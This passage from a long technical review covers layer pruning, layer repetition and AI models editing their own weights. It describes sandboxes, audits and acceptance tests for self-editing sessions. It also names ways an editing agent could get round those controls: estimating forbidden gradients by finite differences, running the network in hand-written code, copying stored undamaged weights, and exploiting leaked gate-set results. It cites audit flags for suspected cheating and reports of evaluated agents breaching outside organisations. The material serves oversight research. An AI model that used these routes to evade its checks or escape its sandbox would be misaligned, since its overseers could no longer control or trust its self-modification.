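Mathematics and function calling, in which the model calls a program by name and supplies its arguments, collapsed everywhere. Knowledge seems to have held up better, but Llama's score on that test fell to about what guessing gives with four options per question. It scored only 32% before pruning and kept 76% of that, or about 24%.

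The damage grew quickly with each layer removed. After losing one layer, Llama kept at least 75% of every ability except mathematics, where it kept 35%. After losing four, it scored at chance on five of the six abilities that Dhoka and colleagues measured. Qwen lost almost all its mathematics and function-calling ability after four of its 28 layers were removed.

Part of this is a loss of correct formatting, since only 6% of the pruned Llama's function calls could be parsed. But Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found a deeper problem in models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They deleted one layer at a time, gave the model sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of its answer. Removing certain middle layers of Llama sharply lowered accuracy, even though the model had no written reasoning steps to get wrong.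 Other deletions left models unable to close their parentheses when writing code. A few deletions, including those of some early layers in Qwen, had little effect, and the models mostly kept their ability to summarise.

These results seem to conflict with earlier reports that many layers are redundant, but those reports mostly measured perplexity or multiple-choice accuracy. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that shallow layers matter most on tests that score the likelihood of given text, while reasoning and generation depend on middle and deep layers. A system that used only multiple-choice tests to decide which layers to delete could therefore remove most of a model's mathematical ability without detecting the loss.

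### What retraining recovers

Engineers usually retrain a model after pruning it. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and trained the pruned models on answers that the original models had written. Llama-3.1-8B regained about 90% of its original accuracy on classification tasks but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out an answer.

They then made recovery as easy as they could by training all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own training problems. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5% on the GSM8K test, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen reached 65.2% (89.4% before pruning) and Mistral reached 11.3% (46.1% before pruning). Much longer training may not close the gap either. In their tests, Minitron, which had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens, kept roughly half of its original GSM8K accuracy, but it differed from the other models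 in too many ways for a clean comparison.

Dhoka and colleagues retrained their small models on far less text. With a million tokens, function calling recovered to between 54% and 97% of its original level, but mathematics only to between 15% and 38%. With 4.48 million tokens, mathematics reached 29% to 58%, but function calling in SmolLM2 fell from 93% to 77%.

They also tested a planner that ran 21 short training trials, estimated how each ability would recover, and divided the training data accordingly. In Qwen, the trials suggested that mathematics would gain at most 10% of its original score, but longer training took it to 29%. Using the trial tokens for plain retraining instead worked at least as well as the planner in every model. A system that changes its own structure would face the same difficulty, because a short test can't show whether an ability is gone or will recover slowly.

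### Running a layer twice, or not at all

An engineer can also change the order in which the program runs a network's layers without changing the stored network. Repeating a layer gives a model more computation without adding weights, but simply applying the layer again to its own output changes the residual stream too much.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, proposed taking smaller steps instead. Let g be a block of layers, so that g(x) is the stream after one ordinary pass. For K passes, they use

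x_new = (1 − 1/K) x + (1/K) g(x)

Suppose the stream is a single number and the block halves it. Starting from 8, one ordinary pass gives 4 and a second one gives 2. Two damped passes give 6 and then 4.5, which is much closer to the 4 that the next layer normally receives.

Chen and colleagues justify this by treating a layer as one coarse step along a smooth curve, which several small steps would follow more accurately. The argument is weaker than it looks, because training fitted the later layers to the result of the coarse step, regardless of how closely that step follows the curve. In their toy network, the error was 0.015 without repetition, 2.88 with plain repetition and 0.36 with damped steps. Damping therefore avoided most of the harm, but the error was still 24 times as high as without repetition.

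Real models did somewhat better. A method that blends the damped result with the ordinary one raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 2.64 points, the largest gain in Chen and colleagues' summary. In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, taking two damped steps through four middle layers raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points and required about 14% more layer computation. Looping six layers lowered the average by 0.82 points, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.73.

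Simply repeating layers sometimes works too. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested the effect of repeating or skipping each contiguous block of layers in Qwen3-8B. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, while repeating or skipping blocks that crossed layer 6 ruined it. With so many blocks tested, the best one will look good partly by luck. But *From Growing to Looping* (2026) also found that repeating four middle layers improved performance on simple reasoning tasks, so the middle of a network seems to tolerate repetition best.

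The best order of layers may depend on the task. In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) searched for a separate order for each of 49 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Using ten example questions with answers per subject, they tried skipping layers and repeating blocks of up to four layers, and kept the order that gave the right answers the highest probability.

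Used alone, these orders helped only two of seven models and lowered the accuracy of another, Qwen3-8B, by 13 points. Štefánik and colleagues then used the model's confidence to choose between the new order and ordinary step-by-step reasoning for each question. This raised average accuracy to 71.2%, compared with 69.2% for reasoning alone. At least one of three methods (the standard order, the new order and reasoning) was right on 81.6% of the questions, so most of the possible gain is lost by choosing the wrong method.

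The method worked best on tasks where step-by-step reasoning did poorly. On a multiple-choice version of the ARC puzzles, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 27.1% with its layers in the standard order, 42.9% with an order fitted to each puzzle's two or three examples, and 54.0% with a vote across the answers from several such orders. Guessing would score 20%, and step-by-step reasoning reached 35.0% at best. Most of the helpful orders repeated a short block of early or middle layers once.

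Training a model to repeat its layers avoids the mismatch with later layers. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) converted existing models to repeat layers by gradually increasing the number of repetitions during further training. The converted models did better at mathematics than the originals with the same amount of computation. In *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), models trained with loops averaged 56.58% to 56.90% over 17 tasks outside mathematics, compared with 53.94% for a model without loops.

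### Systems that choose structural changes

Neither of the November preprints on self-editing tests a change of structure. Fan and colleagues allow only tensors of the same shape, and Zhang and Li allow only low-rank edits to existing matrices, so their models could not add a layer, remove one or run one twice. The rules in both experiments seem to forbid even switching a layer off by setting its output matrices to zero.

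Language models have chosen which layers to change in other networks, usually with a conventional program checking their choices. In *AutoPruner* (2026), an agent proposes which layers to delete from a robot-control model and how to retrain it. A program rejects impossible or repeated proposals, then tests the pruned model on robot tasks and accepts it only if its success rate reaches a set threshold.

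In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) had a Gemini model decide how many weights to set to zero in each layer of Qwen3-8B. After each round, the system restored the previous weights if perplexity had risen by more than 15%. This happened only two to four times in 21 to 40 rounds, which Kodathala and Vunnam take as a sign that the agent learned well. But the limit applies to each round separately, so ten rounds that each raised perplexity by 14% would all pass, even though together they would multiply it by 3.7.

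Setting 43% of the weights to zero reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU from 77.4% to 56.7%. The agent did much better than a fixed pruning pattern, which reduced accuracy to 36.3%, but few users would accept the agent's result. Setting weights to zero also leaves every matrix the same shape, so this was strictly a weight edit.

Designing a new architecture gives the language model more freedom. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the model designs a starting network and divides it into interchangeable parts, and a conventional search then tries combinations. The language model's own proposals improved the network quickly but soon stopped helping, while the conventional search found further gains from there. Weaker language models sometimes failed to produce a set of parts the search could use. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues that language models tend to repeat familiar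 designs and struggle to write complex architectures that run, so its algorithm plans each change and leaves only the remaining details to the model.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests, among other skills, whether a language model can safely remove parts of a network by studying its weights. Its 42 tasks cover reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. The eight compression tasks include deleting unnecessary connections and removing units that can never become active, without running sample data through the network. The gain on each task is multiplied by a factor that falls with damage to the network's other abilities, so a 10% loss in those abilities lowers the score by 20%.

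The five language models scored between 0.177 and 0.238 on compression, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores varied far more on writing small networks from scratch, where the best reached 0.863. Marasini and colleagues conclude that models can't yet compress large language models without data, and the low scores support this. But the scores are lower bounds, because any run flagged for possible cheating counted as 0 until reviewed. The tasks described also involve removing connections and units rather than layers. Above all, the rules didn't allow repeated testing, which Fan and colleagues' model depended on, so an agent that could run the network after each deletion might do better.

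Nobody has yet properly tried letting a language model choose its own layers. Fan and colleagues' setup could fairly easily be extended to do this by letting the model specify an order of layers for each test run, without changing the stored weights.

### Why the old shape is hard to restore

An operator can undo a change to the order in which layers run by restoring the standard order, because the stored network never changed. Adding or deleting layers is harder to reverse than a weight edit, because everything built around the network depends on it having a particular shape.

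Changing a model's structure can break adapters made for the original. If a matrix is widened, a LoRA made for it no longer fits, and the software will report an error. Deleting layers can cause a failure without any warning. When Dhoka and colleagues removed layers 12 and 13 from Llama, they renumbered the remaining layers, so the old layer 14 became layer 12. A LoRA for the original model would apply its layer-12 changes to the old layer 14, and because the shapes match, the software may not report an error. Zhang and Li's stored editing programs refer to layers by number, so they could also edit the wrong layers.

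Adding a layer also affects training, because Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps running averages for every weight, and a new layer has none. *UpLoop* (2026), a method that grows models by copying layers, therefore copies each layer's averages along with its weights.

As a transformer generates text, it caches the keys and values that each attention layer computed for earlier tokens. Any edit to the model makes these out of date, but after a weight edit the cache still matches the model's structure. After a layer is added, the cache has no entries for it. A repeated layer needs separate entries for each pass, so Štefánik and colleagues index the cache by position in the order of execution instead of by layer number. The serving software also has to know how many layers and heads to load.

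Further training can make it impossible to undo an expansion by deleting the new layers. Right after a function-preserving expansion, the larger model is equivalent to the old one, so deleting the new layers doesn't change its output. In Lok's main experiment, deleting them would have restored the old model even after training, because the original layers were frozen. In another run, Lok trained all the weights, and perplexity on the original text rose from 25.9 to 127. Deleting the new layers from that model would leave 12 layers that no longer match the original model.

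Retraining after pruning has the same effect, because it adapts the remaining layers to the gap. Putting the deleted layer back would then produce a network different from both the original and the pruned one. To restore the original, operators need a complete snapshot from before the deletion, along with the adapters and serving code that worked with it.

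## Sandboxing the editing session

A snapshot protects a model only if the editing session can't overwrite the snapshot. When a model edits weights by writing programs, a program with ordinary permissions can delete files, use up the memory, start other programs or contact other machines, whether by mistake or on purpose. Researchers therefore run editing programs in a sandbox.

### Editing code, tested model, deployed model

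The editing code is the Python that the editor writes during a session. It has to read the weights and some practice problems and produce an edit, so it needs very few permissions.

The edited model under test usually runs outside the code's sandbox because it needs graphics processors. In the mathematics experiments it produces only text, which a program grades, so it has little opportunity to act. Even in the image benchmark where the task is to click on part of a screen, Fan and colleagues only checked whether the click fell inside the right box.

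The main risk at this stage is mixing up the editor and the model it is editing. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, both ran in the same software, which had to reload the editor's weights before every reply. If a reload had failed, the edited model would have written the next piece of code. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the loaded weights with the expected one would catch such a failure.

Once deployed, the edited model may have a browser, an email account or permission to run code, so it can do far more damage than a model that only answers test questions.

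The published sandboxes mainly cover the editing code. Zhang and Li's SELFWRITE is a partial exception because its merged model becomes the next editor. Once the system accepts an edit, the edited model writes and runs programs inside the same sandbox. The experiment does not cover other uses of that model.

### Processes, containers and networks

The weakest form of separation is an ordinary process, a running program with its own memory. The operating system normally stops it from changing another program's memory, but lets it open any file its user account can open. A container also restricts which files, network connections and other processes the program can access, though it still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel, which adds another barrier.

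In the first version of their experiment, Fan and colleagues ran the editing session as an ordinary process under the same user account as their own software, so it could read that software's files and settings. In the second version, they restricted the session to its working folder and the functions provided for editing.

WeightBench, the benchmark by Marasini and colleagues, has the strongest isolation of the four studies compared here and uses the same Linux features as containers. The agent can read only the task's public files and its working folder, can write only to that folder, and can't start compilers or interpreters for other languages.

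Network access is easier to cut off when a model edits itself. The agents in WeightBench use commercial models, so they must contact an outside server for every reply. Marasini and colleagues therefore left two connections open, one to the language model and one to a local service that provides weights. A model with 27 billion weights can run on the researchers' own machine, and Zhang and Li gave its editing code no network access.

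Fan and colleagues checked the text of each piece of code before running it, and rejected code that used the network, started another process or loaded a model. Such a check is weaker than removing the network connection, because it blocks only what its author thought of.

### Time, memory and handles

Limits on time and memory stop a faulty program from holding up everything else. Fan and colleagues stopped each run after ten minutes. Zhang and Li allowed each final program 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. The eight programs in each generation also shared two hours of GPU time.

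A time limit can change the edit. In an exploratory experiment by Li and colleagues, one program read the clock and stopped its search after 220 seconds. The machine was busy, so the program had examined only 524 of 688 units by then, and a full search produces different weights. Rerunning an editing program on the same weights therefore gives the same edit only if the program doesn't depend on the clock or on uncontrolled randomness. A sandbox could hide the clock and limit the number of operations instead.

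Zhang and Li also prevented the editing code from accessing the model directly. The code calls a fixed set of tools, which return handles, or labels for objects that trusted software holds outside the sandbox. For example, the editor can request the average output of layer 44 on its wrong answers, then pass the handle it receives to another tool that calculates a direction.

Every request goes through trusted software, which can check it. The tools that measure activations accept only problems the editor is allowed to see, and no tool accepts the number of a problem from the hidden gate set. If the editor needs a calculation that the tools don't offer, it can send code and up to four weight tensors to a separate sandbox without a GPU.

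### Blocking gradients and counting arithmetic

Some restrictions protect the validity of the experiment rather than the computer. For example, Fan and colleagues' ban on gradients hardly makes a session safer, but it supports their claim that the model worked out the edit itself.

An editor can still estimate a gradient without calling any gradient function. It changes a weight w by a small amount ε, measures the loss L again, and computes

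(L(w + ε) − L(w)) / ε

This is called a finite difference. Li and colleagues barred editing programs from using finite differences of quantities computed from the network's output. Their automatic audit looked only for finite differences of scores based on correct answers, so it missed three sessions that used other quantities. The researchers found those sessions by reading the code and kept the results apart from their main evidence.

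Some WeightBench tasks forbid running the network at all, which is harder to enforce because an agent that can read the weights could do the network's calculations itself in ordinary Python. A simple limit on arithmetic wouldn't prevent this, because legitimate analysis often takes more arithmetic than running the network. Multiplying a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix by one vector takes 50 million operations, while finding all of the matrix's singular values and vectors takes more than 100 billion.

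Marasini and colleagues instead track how the weights are used. Their software looks for a weight matrix applied to activations, followed by a nonlinear function and another weight matrix, which is the pattern of a network running. It has to make an exception for a calculation that looks similar. If every input to a layer lies between l and u, the layer's largest possible output before its bias is

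max(W, 0)u + min(W, 0)l

Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −3, a bias of −3, and inputs between 0 and 1. Its largest possible value before activation is 2·1 − 3·0 − 3 = −1. If the unit replaces negative values with 0, its output is always 0, so an editor can safely delete it. The software does this calculation by separating the positive weights from the negative ones.

### A fresh run for the final program

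By the end of a SELFWRITE session, the Python process may contain leftover state from 30 rounds of trial and error, so Zhang and Li run the final program in a fresh sandbox, where the result can't depend on a forgotten variable. The program may still load edits that the editor saved to files while exploring, so anyone who reviews or reruns it needs those files too.

Fan and colleagues took whatever edit was on disk when the session ended. In its first session, the 27B model decided to withdraw its edit, and its last message contained the code to remove it. The system didn't run code from last messages in that session, so an edit that changed ten matrices stayed on disk. The researchers counted the session as a withdrawal because that was the model's stated decision, but a system that automatically installed the stored file would have deployed the edit.

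### Why an edit should be plain numbers

Trusted software outside the sandbox has to load the edit into the model, so the edit's file format matters. Python's pickle format, which PyTorch has long used for saved models, can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded. If the editing program returned a pickle file, those instructions could run outside the sandbox with all the permissions of the software that loaded it. By default, recent versions of PyTorch restrict what a file may contain, which reduces this risk, but pickle still isn't a good choice for files from an untrusted program.

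Loading weights from a plain format such as safetensors doesn't run any code from the file. The file contains a header with each tensor's name, shape, data type and position, followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory.

Plain data is also easy to check. For example, a rank-2 edit to a 5,000 by 6,000 matrix consists of a 5,000 by 2 matrix and a 2 by 6,000 matrix. Together they contain 22,000 numbers, or 44,000 bytes at two bytes each, and the loader can reject tensors of any other size.

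Fan and colleagues' save function works similarly. The editor supplies a tensor's name and new values. The function rejects tensors that the rules protect, tensors of the wrong shape, and values that are infinite or undefined. In SELFWRITE, the final program returns a handle to an edit that the trusted software already holds, so the software doesn't have to open a file written by the editor's code.

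Some changes can't be reduced to numbers in this way. A new order of layers can be written as a list of numbers, but a new kind of layer needs new code, which would run outside the editing sandbox whenever someone used the model.

Sharing edits between networks also requires code. Li and colleagues reran ten editing programs on five image networks trained from different random starting points. On average, each program kept between 83% and 110% of its original gain, whereas copying the finished numbers gained almost nothing. Anyone who reuses such a program should run it in a sandbox and load only the numbers it produces.

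### What the studies blocked and what they only checked

Instructions alone don't prevent anything, and logs help only if someone examines them. The four studies differed in how much they relied on software, instructions and records.

| Study | Blocked by software | Left to instructions or later checks | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, first version | Gradients, model loading, new processes and network use, but not reading files | Not running the network inside Python; not making the model stop early on every problem | All code and replies |
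| Fan and colleagues, second version | Also files outside the working folder, and a reserved set of practice problems | The same rules | Also the result of a final check on the reserved problems |
| Zhang and Li (SELFWRITE) | Network use, hidden problems and edits above the size limits; no gradient tool available | Choice of method, with one suggested in the prompt | Every candidate program and its test result |
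| Li and colleagues (WeightCode) | For finished programs: network use, libraries other than NumPy, runs over 300 seconds and edits above the size limits | Not using finite differences; scoring at most eight candidate edits against the labelled examples | Number of settings scored; final programs, which researchers also read |
| Marasini and colleagues (WeightBench) | Other files, all but two network connections, model-running libraries and compilers | Not running the network in hand-written code, which the software tries to detect | Model runs, arithmetic on weights, network traffic and the agent's transcript |

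The difference between blocking and checking matters most for Fan and colleagues' repair experiment. The undamaged weights were on disk, so an editor could have restored the model perfectly by copying them. They state that file access was not blocked, but no code run opened the undamaged weights. They scanned all 573 code runs from the nine sessions they analysed in the first version and read every turn. Only the 2B model's code went outside its folder, where it loaded part of the experiment's software and created an empty folder next to it.

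The repaired weights support this account. None of the 139,264 values in the repaired rows matches the original, and the rows resemble the originals no more than random noise does. The model therefore almost certainly made the repair without copying the answer. But the check shows only how these models behaved, and a more capable model might have looked for the file.

WeightBench records events in a ledger designed to reveal tampering. Each new entry eₜ gets a fingerprint

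hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

where H turns its input into a short code and hₜ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. This works only if someone stores the latest fingerprint where the agent can't replace it.

After each run, an automatic audit checks for 28 kinds of suspicious event. In Marasini and colleagues' experiments, it flagged 39 of the 312 runs, including 13 of the 42 by DeepSeek v4-flash but only one of the 77 by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nobody had reviewed the flagged runs when the paper came out, so it isn't clear how many broke the rules.

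Marasini and colleagues also tested the audit with scripted agents. It caught 28 of 29 kinds of cheating, and the sandbox blocked the remaining one without raising a flag. None of the 30 honest scripts triggered a false alarm, but 30 scripts are too few to rule out occasional ones. An audit that wrongly flagged 5% of honest scripts would still have about a 21% chance of passing all 30. Real agents also write more varied code than test scripts do.

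### When isolation fails

A sandbox protects a system only if it is configured correctly. Many agent tools start Python in a mode that ignores certain settings, which would have switched off WeightBench's arithmetic counter even without any attempt to cheat. Marasini and colleagues noticed this and installed the counter in a read-only folder that Python still uses in that mode.

Two incidents in 2026 show that isolation can also fail at large AI companies. OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, describes how supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The company's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported a halt to external security evaluations.

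Both incidents are relevant to self-editing, even though neither involved a model editing its own weights and the models were far more capable than the 27B models in the self-editing experiments. A self-editing session also depends on someone having closed every connection that should be closed. Before each session, operators can run a harmless script inside the sandbox that tries to open a forbidden file and reach an outside address. If either attempt succeeds, the session shouldn't start. Operators should repeat the test after any software change. In a system like SELFWRITE, they should also allow for later editors being more capable than the first.

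Even a perfect sandbox doesn't show how an accepted edit will affect the model's later behavior. The edit leaves the sandbox as numbers that might make the model more willing to delete a user's files. A mathematics test wouldn't reveal this, because it gives the model no files to delete. Zhang and Li describe their sandbox, size limits, hidden tests and stored programs as "safe self-modification". These measures control how the system makes and selects an edit, but they don't test what the merged model would do with a user's email or files.

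A deployed model therefore needs a separate sandbox suited to its work. Operators could begin with simulated tools that record each request without carrying it out, and compare the edited model's requests with the unedited model's on the same tasks. They could then allow real actions gradually, starting with ones that are easy to reverse, since restoring the old weights won't recall an email the edited model has already sent.

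## Tests that decide whether a change is kept

A self-modifying system makes far more bad edits than good ones, so it needs a rule for choosing which to keep. The rule often has to detect gains of one or two percentage points, but scores on a test of a few hundred problems can easily vary that much by chance.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

A paired test gives the edited and the unedited model the same problems. For problem i, let dᵢ be the share of answers that the edited model gets right minus the share that the unedited model gets right. Over m problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are

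δ = (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢ

SE = √( Σᵢ (dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

The standard error of an edit's estimated gain is the typical distance between that estimate and the gain that would be measured on an unlimited supply of similar problems. An edit with no effect will have an estimated gain more than two standard errors above zero only about 2% of the time.

Suppose an unedited model solves 60 of 100 problems and the edited model solves 65 of the same 100, because the edit fixed eight failures and spoiled three successes. The estimated gain is 5 points, with a standard error of 3.3. If the two models had answered different sets of 100 problems, the standard error would have been 6.8. Pairing the results by testing both models on the same problems reduces the standard error about as much as using four times as many problems would. It helps because some problems are easy for both models and others are hard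 for both, and these differences cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

Shared seeds remove some of the remaining noise. A seed fixes the random numbers that a model uses to pick its tokens, so both models write the same text until the edit leads to a different token. After that, they continue from different texts and the shared numbers help much less. In answers thousands of tokens long, shared problems probably reduce the noise more than shared seeds do. Fan and colleagues note that their software can't reproduce an answer exactly, so even the same weights and seed may give two different answers.

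The formula counts problems rather than answers because a model's eight answers to one problem tend to succeed or fail together. As a result, 490 problems with eight answers each give much less information than 3,920 separate problems. Fan and colleagues used a test that accounts for this on their held-out results. If an edit does nothing, each dᵢ could just as well have had the opposite sign, so a program flips the signs at random 100,000 times and counts how often the average gain is at least as large as the real one. This happened 3.8% of the time for the first version's edit, and less than once in 100,000 for the edits from sessions 2 and 8 of the second version.

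Pairing doesn't correct for a biased choice of problems. In its first session, the 27B model tried an edit on ten problems where it had fallen into a loop, and the edited model solved more of them. On a broader set of 30 problems, the difference was close to zero.

### Three acceptance rules

Once a system has an estimate, it can use it in quite different ways.

| | Fan and colleagues, second version | Zhang and Li | Yao |
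|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 256 reserved problems, two answers each | 500 hidden problems, four answers each | 48 validation problems for reasoning models |
| Compared with | The original model | The current model | The model before the edit |
| Decision | The editor decides after one check | The largest gain of up to eight wins if it is above zero | The gain, its z-score and a retention test must all reach fixed thresholds |
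| Test of other abilities | None | None | Yes |

In Fan and colleagues' second version, the editor can try many variants on practice problems, but the system checks only the edit that the editor finally chooses. An edit that won by luck during the session therefore has to succeed again on different problems. Five of the eight sessions reached this check:

| Session | Gain in the check, with standard error (points) | Editor's decision | Held-out gain, with 95% interval (points) |
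|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 (1.2) | Submitted | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | +6.6 (1.5) | Submitted | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 5 | +0.2 (1.2) | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 6 | +0.2 (1.2) | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 8 | +2.5 (1.2) | Submitted | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

A fixed threshold of two standard errors would have led to the same five decisions, so letting the model decide did no harm here. Letting it decide is still risky, because the 9B model, which had no such check, submitted an edit that left it unable to solve anything.

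The edits from sessions 1 and 8 did equally well in the check, but their gains on the held-out test differed by six points. Part of this gap is noise. The check also cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the held-out test allowed 16,384, so the check may have missed most of the benefit of session 8's edit on long answers.

Comparing each edit with the original model also allows a worse edit to replace a better one already in use. Session 8's edit never had to beat session 2's. Had the sessions run in reverse order, the model in use would have gone from 63.8% to 61.3% and then to 57.8%, and every submission would still have passed a threshold of two standard errors. Testing each edit against the model in use, as Zhang and Li do, avoids this.

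Yao's rule accepts an edit only if

δ ≥ τ, z = δ/SE ≥ z_min, and retention change ≥ −ε

If an edit fails any of the tests, the system returns to a snapshot from before the edit. The minimum gain τ excludes improvements too small to be worth a change. The minimum z-score excludes gains that could easily be luck, and the retention test excludes edits that damage other abilities by more than ε. In the version that picks the kind of edit automatically, a clipping repair needs a gain of at least 1 point, and some other kinds of edit need half a point.

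GLM-Z1-9B shows why the retention test matters. The model ends its reasoning with three ordinary tokens instead of one special token, so the edit that makes it more likely to stop had to raise the score of a token that also appears in other text. This added 7.2 points on MATH-500 but made the model's answers to school mathematics and programming problems shorter and less accurate. The rule rejected the edit and left the model unchanged. A rule based only on MATH-500 might well have accepted it.

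With 48 problems and one answer each, a single problem is worth 2.1 points. An edit that fixes five problems and spoils one gains 8.3 points, but its z-score is only 1.7. This precision was enough for Yao because the successful edits for looping models gained 20 points or more in mathematics. But a retention test with so few problems could miss a loss of several points.

A system that checks one edit at a time can also reject a useful first step. Yao gave the procedure an image network with corrupted weights and heavily distorted input pictures. Repairing the weights first brought no measurable gain, because the distortion hid the benefit. When the procedure first adjusted the network to the distortion, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 32.0%. A system could avoid this problem by testing some edits in pairs, but this would require many more tests.

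### Picking the best of eight

Zhang and Li's rule has a weakness that comes from choosing the best of several results. Suppose that eight edits have no effect, and that noise makes each one equally likely to look better or worse than the current model. If the eight results are independent, the chance that at least one looks better is

1 − 0.5⁸ = 0.996

If eight edits have no real effect and the measurement noise is normally distributed, the best of them will look 1.42 standard errors better on average. A rule that accepts any gain above zero would almost always accept one of these useless edits and overstate its value.

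SELFWRITE's results are not fully independent, because the system compares all eight candidates with the same test run of the current model. If the current model scored low by chance in that run, all eight look better. If none of the edits has any effect, the comparison is equivalent to nine equally good models taking a test once each, and an edited model wins unless the current model comes first. The chance of that is 8/9, or 89%. The winner's average lead falls to 1.42/√2, or about one standard error, because the current model's noise affects all the candidates equally and can't help one beat another. If some of the edits are harmful, as many probably were, useless edits have fewer rivals, but the chance of any false winner also falls.

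Applying this requires the standard error of a gain on the gate set. Zhang and Li's system computes an interval for each gain, but they don't report these intervals, so the standard error can only be roughly estimated from their held-out results. The original model got 76.3% of its answers right and solved 82.6% of the problems at least once in four attempts. These figures fit a model that always succeeds or always fails on about four-fifths of the problems and has chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1 on the rest. Under that assumption, the standard error for 500 problems with four answers each is about 0.6 percentage points. It would be larger if edits help on some problems and hurt on others, and smaller if shared seeds leave many answers the same.

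The accepted gain of 0.10 points is then a sixth of a standard error, which is less than the best of eight useless edits would typically gain. It is no evidence that the third edit helped, and the edit may have made the model slightly worse. The gains of 0.50 and 0.70 points are also weak evidence on their own. The first gain, 1.20 points, is two standard errors, but the best of eight useless edits would do that well about one time in nine.

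The system retests the current model in each generation with the same seed, and the reported gains add up exactly to the total. The retest therefore seems to reproduce the winning score. Candidates in the next generation then have to beat that score, including any luck in it, so luck doesn't simply add up over the generations. If all 40 possible candidates had been useless, the final score would have been the highest of 41 test runs, on average about 0.9 points above the first run by the same rough estimate of the noise.

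The actual gain on the gate set was 2.50 points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it. The gain on the held-out set was 1.45 points. The difference of 1.05 points is close to 0.9, but both gains are so uncertain that this may be a coincidence. With a standard error of 0.6, the 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from about 0.3 to 2.6 points. The edits therefore probably helped, but the improvement could be quite small.

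A stricter threshold would reject most of the useless edits that now pass. To keep the chance of accepting any of eight useless edits below 5%, the system would have to require a gain of about 2.5 standard errors, or 1.5 points here. None of SELFWRITE's four accepted edits would have passed. But an edit with a true gain of 1 point would also pass only about one time in five. With 2,000 gate problems instead of 500, the standard error and the threshold would both halve, and the same edit would pass about four times in five.

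It takes less compute to choose a winner on the 500 problems and then test only that winner and the current model on a second set. The second estimate is free of selection bias because only one edit is tested on that set. Fan and colleagues' reserved check works this way.

### Using the same gate set again

Reusing a gate set also gives a change more chances to pass by luck. Fan and colleagues planned up to two looks at session 8's held-out results, so they required a p-value below 2.94% at each look instead of the usual 5%. They didn't need the second look. Such a correction works when the number of looks is fixed in advance and the results don't influence the edit.

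In SELFWRITE, test results influence later edits. Editors can't read the gate problems, but they see each earlier candidate's accuracy and gain, and the ID numbers of the problems it fixed and broke. A list that marks each of 500 problems as fixed, broken or unchanged can reveal up to 792 bits of information, compared with one bit for a decision to accept or reject.

An editor can use information about which gate problems each candidate fixed without knowing what the problems are. The toolkit includes functions that compare the problems two candidates fixed, reload earlier candidates and combine them, so an editor could combine two edits that fixed different gate problems. The result would suit these 500 problems better than it suits mathematics in general. This overfitting can also happen without any attempt to cheat, because the system shows each editor the best earlier programs, and some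 of them will have scored well partly because they happened to suit the gate set.

Retesting a winning edit on the same problems with new random seeds would remove only some of the luck. It would reveal whether the edit won because of the particular tokens the model sampled, but an edit that happens to suit those problems would win again.

The published results don't show how much of SELFWRITE's gap between gate and held-out gains comes from leaked information and how much from picking the best of eight. Zhang and Li recorded the held-out score after every generation but reported only the first and last. The scores in between would show whether the gap grew as editors learned more about the gate set.

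The best remedy is a fresh gate set for each generation. The pool had 14,738 problems, so five sets of 500 would have taken about a sixth of it. This would need little extra computation, since the system already retests the current model each generation. Researchers would have to set the problems aside at the start, because the editing programs can read the training problems and their answers. Gate scores from different generations would no longer be comparable, but the paired gains would still be valid.

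When hidden test problems are scarce, the system can give editors less information about their results. It could report only whether it accepted an edit, or round the gains to the nearest point. A reusable holdout, a more elaborate version of this idea, compares a candidate's result on open practice problems with its result on hidden ones, and normally reports only the practice result. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden result with random noise added. Most reports then reveal very little about the hidden problems.

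Fan and colleagues' second version used the same reserved problems in every session. This leaked nothing to the editor because each session started afresh, with no record of earlier checks. However, this also meant the model couldn't learn from its earlier attempts.

### A validation margin and a capacity cap

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with a mathematical guarantee that holds no matter how many edits a system tries. The rule builds on their theorem about capacity limits, described earlier.

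They measure the capacity of a family of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a rule that answers yes to all numbers above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. It can give a single number either label, but given two numbers, it can't answer yes to the smaller and no to the larger. In these terms, a self-modifying learner keeps its worst-case guarantee if and only if

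sup VC(H) < ∞

where the supremum (the least upper limit) covers every family H that the learner's own rules for changing itself allow it to reach.

The condition is sufficient because of a standard result. If the capacity is at most K, then with probability 1 − δ every function in the family has a true error within

ε ≈ c√((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

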